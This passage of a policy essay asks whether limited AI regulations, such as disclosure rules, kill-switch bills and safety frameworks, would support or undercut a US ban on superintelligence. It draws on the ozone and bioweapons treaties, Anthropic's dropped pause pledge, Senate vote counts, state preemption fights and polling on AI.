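- The evidence improved at the right time. Shortly after the agreement, measurements over Antarctica showed that chlorine from CFCs was causing the hole.
- A few companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.
- The protocol required regular scientific reviews. A large enough majority of members could then tighten the cuts without every country ratifying a new treaty.
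- Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

AI shares some of these conditions. Only a few companies train frontier models, and legislators could copy the review procedure. For example, Congress could let an agency lengthen a waiting period or lower a capability threshold if evaluators found that AI research was speeding up. Without such a clause, the agency would have to wait for Congress to pass another law.

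Superintelligence has no obvious substitute, however. Companies could sell specialized AI systems and their existing models, but investors who expect one company to dominate the world economy would probably consider these a poor replacement. Governments also had time to tighten the CFC limits because damage to the ozone layer was gradual, mostly reversible, and roughly proportional to emissions. But AI companies that do research at half speed may still build a superintelligence, and its first serious failure could be permanent.

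Secret AI research is also harder to detect than banned CFC production, because it doesn't leave anything in the air for scientists to sample. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that somebody was making a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention was a full ban from the start. It prohibited countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

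The Soviet Union helped write the convention and violated it from the beginning. It expanded its secret programme in the 1970s, partly through a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

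Governments had been able to agree on the convention because they seemed to be giving up little. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and many officers doubted their military value. For the same reason, nobody insisted on inspections. Inspections would also have been difficult, because laboratories that make vaccines can grow pathogens for weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States also had a secret biological weapons program. An unverified ban can therefore encourage cheating even by people who would prefer that nobody had the weapons.

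Some of the limited rules for AI would supply what this convention lacked, such as inspectors, records and protection for whistleblowers. That is a reason to build them before a prohibition, or at least alongside it. The comparison fits secret research on training methods better than large training runs, which are easier to find than a biological laboratory.

The Biological Weapons Convention also shows that a prohibition can reduce pressure for limited rules. Governments negotiated inspections for it from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The convention had also committed its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the chemical convention now has 193 parties and an organization that conducts inspections and monitors the destruction of stockpiles. A ban with inspections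 therefore did follow a ban without them, but it took 21 years and covered different weapons.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example from AI of a limited rule that changed over time. In the 2023 version, the company promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

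Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests of dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, which made it hard to prove that a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had done less than the company had hoped when it wrote the first version.

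These reasons are serious, since a pause that only gave the lead to a less careful company might well do harm. But all of them were foreseeable in 2023, and Anthropic dropped the promise before it had been tested. A rule that a company can rewrite when following it puts the company at a disadvantage gives the public much less protection than it seemed to.

This supports part of the displacement argument. For more than two years, people could cite the pledge as evidence that at least one developer would stop when necessary, and some of them may have felt less need for a law. But the safety frameworks that California now requires resemble the ones that Anthropic and other companies first wrote voluntarily, so the voluntary policies also helped legislators write a binding rule, although legislators left out the promise to pause.

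A law wouldn't weaken in quite the same way, because a company couldn't change it alone. But it would also be hard to strengthen. If Congress passes a lenient law in 2027, campaigners will need a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and a willing president to strengthen it.

### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A bill's opponents in the Senate can normally block it by filibuster, a refusal to end debate, unless 60 senators vote to proceed. The table shows how many Republicans would have to support an AI bill if every Democrat did:

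| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

These are minimums, since some Democrats would probably vote against a ban. Wiblin thinks that an AI bill could get 60 votes in the Senate, but that a strong one couldn't survive a veto at today's level of concern. On election night, Trump vowed to veto Democratic legislation (AP, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*), but he has also promised to work with Democrats (Landers 2026, *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*).

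Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, wants the ban and the pause at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1", according to The Standard. Unless Trump or a quarter of the Republican senators change their minds, a vote on the bill would mostly show where members stand.

It is also unclear how strong a mandate Congress has to act on AI. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Wiblin, who wants strong legislation, thinks AI was only the fourth or fifth most important issue, and AP's account of the result emphasizes prices, the Iran war and corruption. People who voted against a noisy data centre near their home also may not have views on superintelligence.

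### What both parties support

Several narrower measures have sponsors in both parties. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of any system that could cause catastrophic harm.

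This bill comes closest of the bipartisan measures to being a step toward a prohibition, because a government would need the same power and the same equipment to enforce one. But the bill would leave the decision to use that power to a member of the president's cabinet, so a president who opposed slowing down could leave it unused.

In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members so far. They plan to help write AI bills and, when a system malfunctions, to assess the cause and inform Congress. The outgoing Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and his likely Democratic successor, Hakeem Jeffries, support adding limits on chip exports to this year's defence bill.

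Wiblin suggests a few ways to make progress despite a veto. Congress could require companies to protect their models from theft before training more powerful ones, a rule he expects both parties to like. It could fund CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, through a bill that the president can't easily reject because it also funds the government. Senators could refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI differ sharply from their own. Committees could also make company employees answer questions under oath, for example about how much computing power their companies are using to train models.

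Most of these would build the government's knowledge and staff without giving companies formal approval for anything, so they are less likely than a licensing law to take the place of a prohibition. Hearings are an especially good choice because they need no presidential signature and could produce evidence for stricter rules, but they could also make legislators feel that they had acted when they had only asked questions.

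A bill may lose its Republican support if its terms become stricter. The FRONTIER Act's original sponsors were Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Lau and colleagues say that Trahan is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. If she does, the House could still pass the bill, but it would have more trouble in the Senate.

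### Overriding state laws

A federal law can displace stricter state rules by making them void, which lawyers call preemption. AI companies want preemption because complying with one law is easier than complying with 50, and supporters of stricter rules mostly oppose it.

The federal government has tried several ways to block state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year ban in June 2026.

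The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline under which federal law would instead set a minimum standard, and any state law that protected people better would remain in force.

The White House has also opposed individual state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate. Fiefia later defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so Republican voters evidently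 didn't punish him for the bill.

In May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says that preemption isn't a goal in itself and that companies need consistent rules. This is a reasonable request, since states might define the same product differently. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia's reply to the idea of a temporary freeze: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but thinks states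 should keep their authority over matters such as deepfakes and fraud.

For supporters of a prohibition, the important question is whether California could still stop a training run within its borders. A federal preemption clause limited to transparency, audits and incident reports might leave the state free to do so, though companies would surely argue otherwise in court. If the federal law set only a minimum standard, California could pass stricter rules without waiting for a new president. Wiblin wants the state to act at once as a stopgap. If Congress instead passed a weak federal law in exchange for a broad freeze on state laws, the displacement argument would be literally correct, because limited rules would block stricter ones.

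### What voters say they want

Polls can show whether people who support a ban would also accept weaker measures. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports on a poll about Sanders and Casar's bill by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, but doesn't give the exact question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

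Other polls asked about the speed of AI development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, and an Arabic news report, Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives the results for all four. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that set caution against competition with China.

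| Source | What the poll asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common Dreams | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Mousicos | View of companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | What American AI companies should do about "powerful AI systems" | 30% stop until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% speed up |
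| Quinnipiac University Poll | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Los Angeles Times | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Gallup | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly |
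| Balara | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

A majority supports a ban when the alternative is doing nothing, but when slowing down is also an option, more people choose it than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This gives the displacement argument some support, because a limited law might satisfy many voters. But a question about stopping work on "powerful AI systems" isn't equivalent to one about banning superintelligence. Stopping that work sounds like a larger sacrifice, because nobody has superintelligence yet. A person could consistently want to slow down today's AI and ban superintelligence.

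The Data for Progress question also combined two policies, so it can't show how many people would support the permanent ban without the temporary pause. Gallup and Quinnipiac mentioned one drawback in their surveys, slower development, which makes their large majorities more convincing. They didn't mention higher prices, lost jobs or a Chinese lead. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% also said it was important to keep competing with China, and some of them might stop supporting a ban that China hadn't joined.

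Party differences are modest by American standards. Sanders and Casar's proposal had support from 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. The gap was wider on whether AI was developing too fast, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans agreeing. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 50% of Republicans opposed the 2025 attempt to preempt state laws and 31% supported it, though the organization was campaigning against the measure. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that voters in battleground areas overwhelmingly favoured a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test.

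Republican legislators are therefore more hostile to regulation than many of their voters are. That leaves room for a stricter law, but opinions like these often don't change how people vote.

### Results that would favour each effect

Before Congress passes anything, a survey experiment could measure how much limited rules would reduce voters' support for a ban on superintelligence. A pollster would tell a random half of the respondents that Congress had just made safety tests mandatory, then ask everyone whether they supported a ban. If support was 58% among those not told about the tests but only 45% among those told, a testing law would probably greatly reduce public pressure for a ban. If support was the same in both groups, campaigners would have less to fear from such a law. Detecting a difference as small as five points would take about 1,500 people in each group, which is affordable.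 The experiment would miss slower effects, such as campaigners losing donors over several years.

The state laws provide some early evidence for the stepping-stone argument. New York and Illinois borrowed from California's law, and Illinois added independent audits, so the first law evidently didn't satisfy everyone. But none of these laws stops a company from training a model. The argument would have much better support if a state that already required disclosure later limited self-improvement or large training runs, and its legislators cited the disclosures as their reason.

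If Congress passes the revised FRONTIER Act, the ban might gain sponsors who have read alarming audits of self-improvement, or lose sponsors who say the new law deserves time to work. The reasons members give would be better evidence of the law's effect than the number of sponsors, because another accident could increase support for every kind of AI law at once.

Companies' behavior could also be evidence on this question. Common Dreams reports that Bullock wants Congress to write the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. If Anthropic supported that bill and later accepted stricter limits, it would be acting like DuPont in 1988. If it supported a binding law only when the law blocked stronger ones, that would be evidence that limited rules take the place of a prohibition.

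Limited rules could help or hinder a prohibition after a serious accident. Wiblin expects that winning over Trump or a supermajority in Congress will take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack, and guesses that the public will then demand to "ban superintelligence". If officials already had inspectors inside the companies and the legal power to halt training, they could begin enforcing a ban within days. But a company might show that it had passed every required test, and persuade Congress to improve the tests and let training resume.
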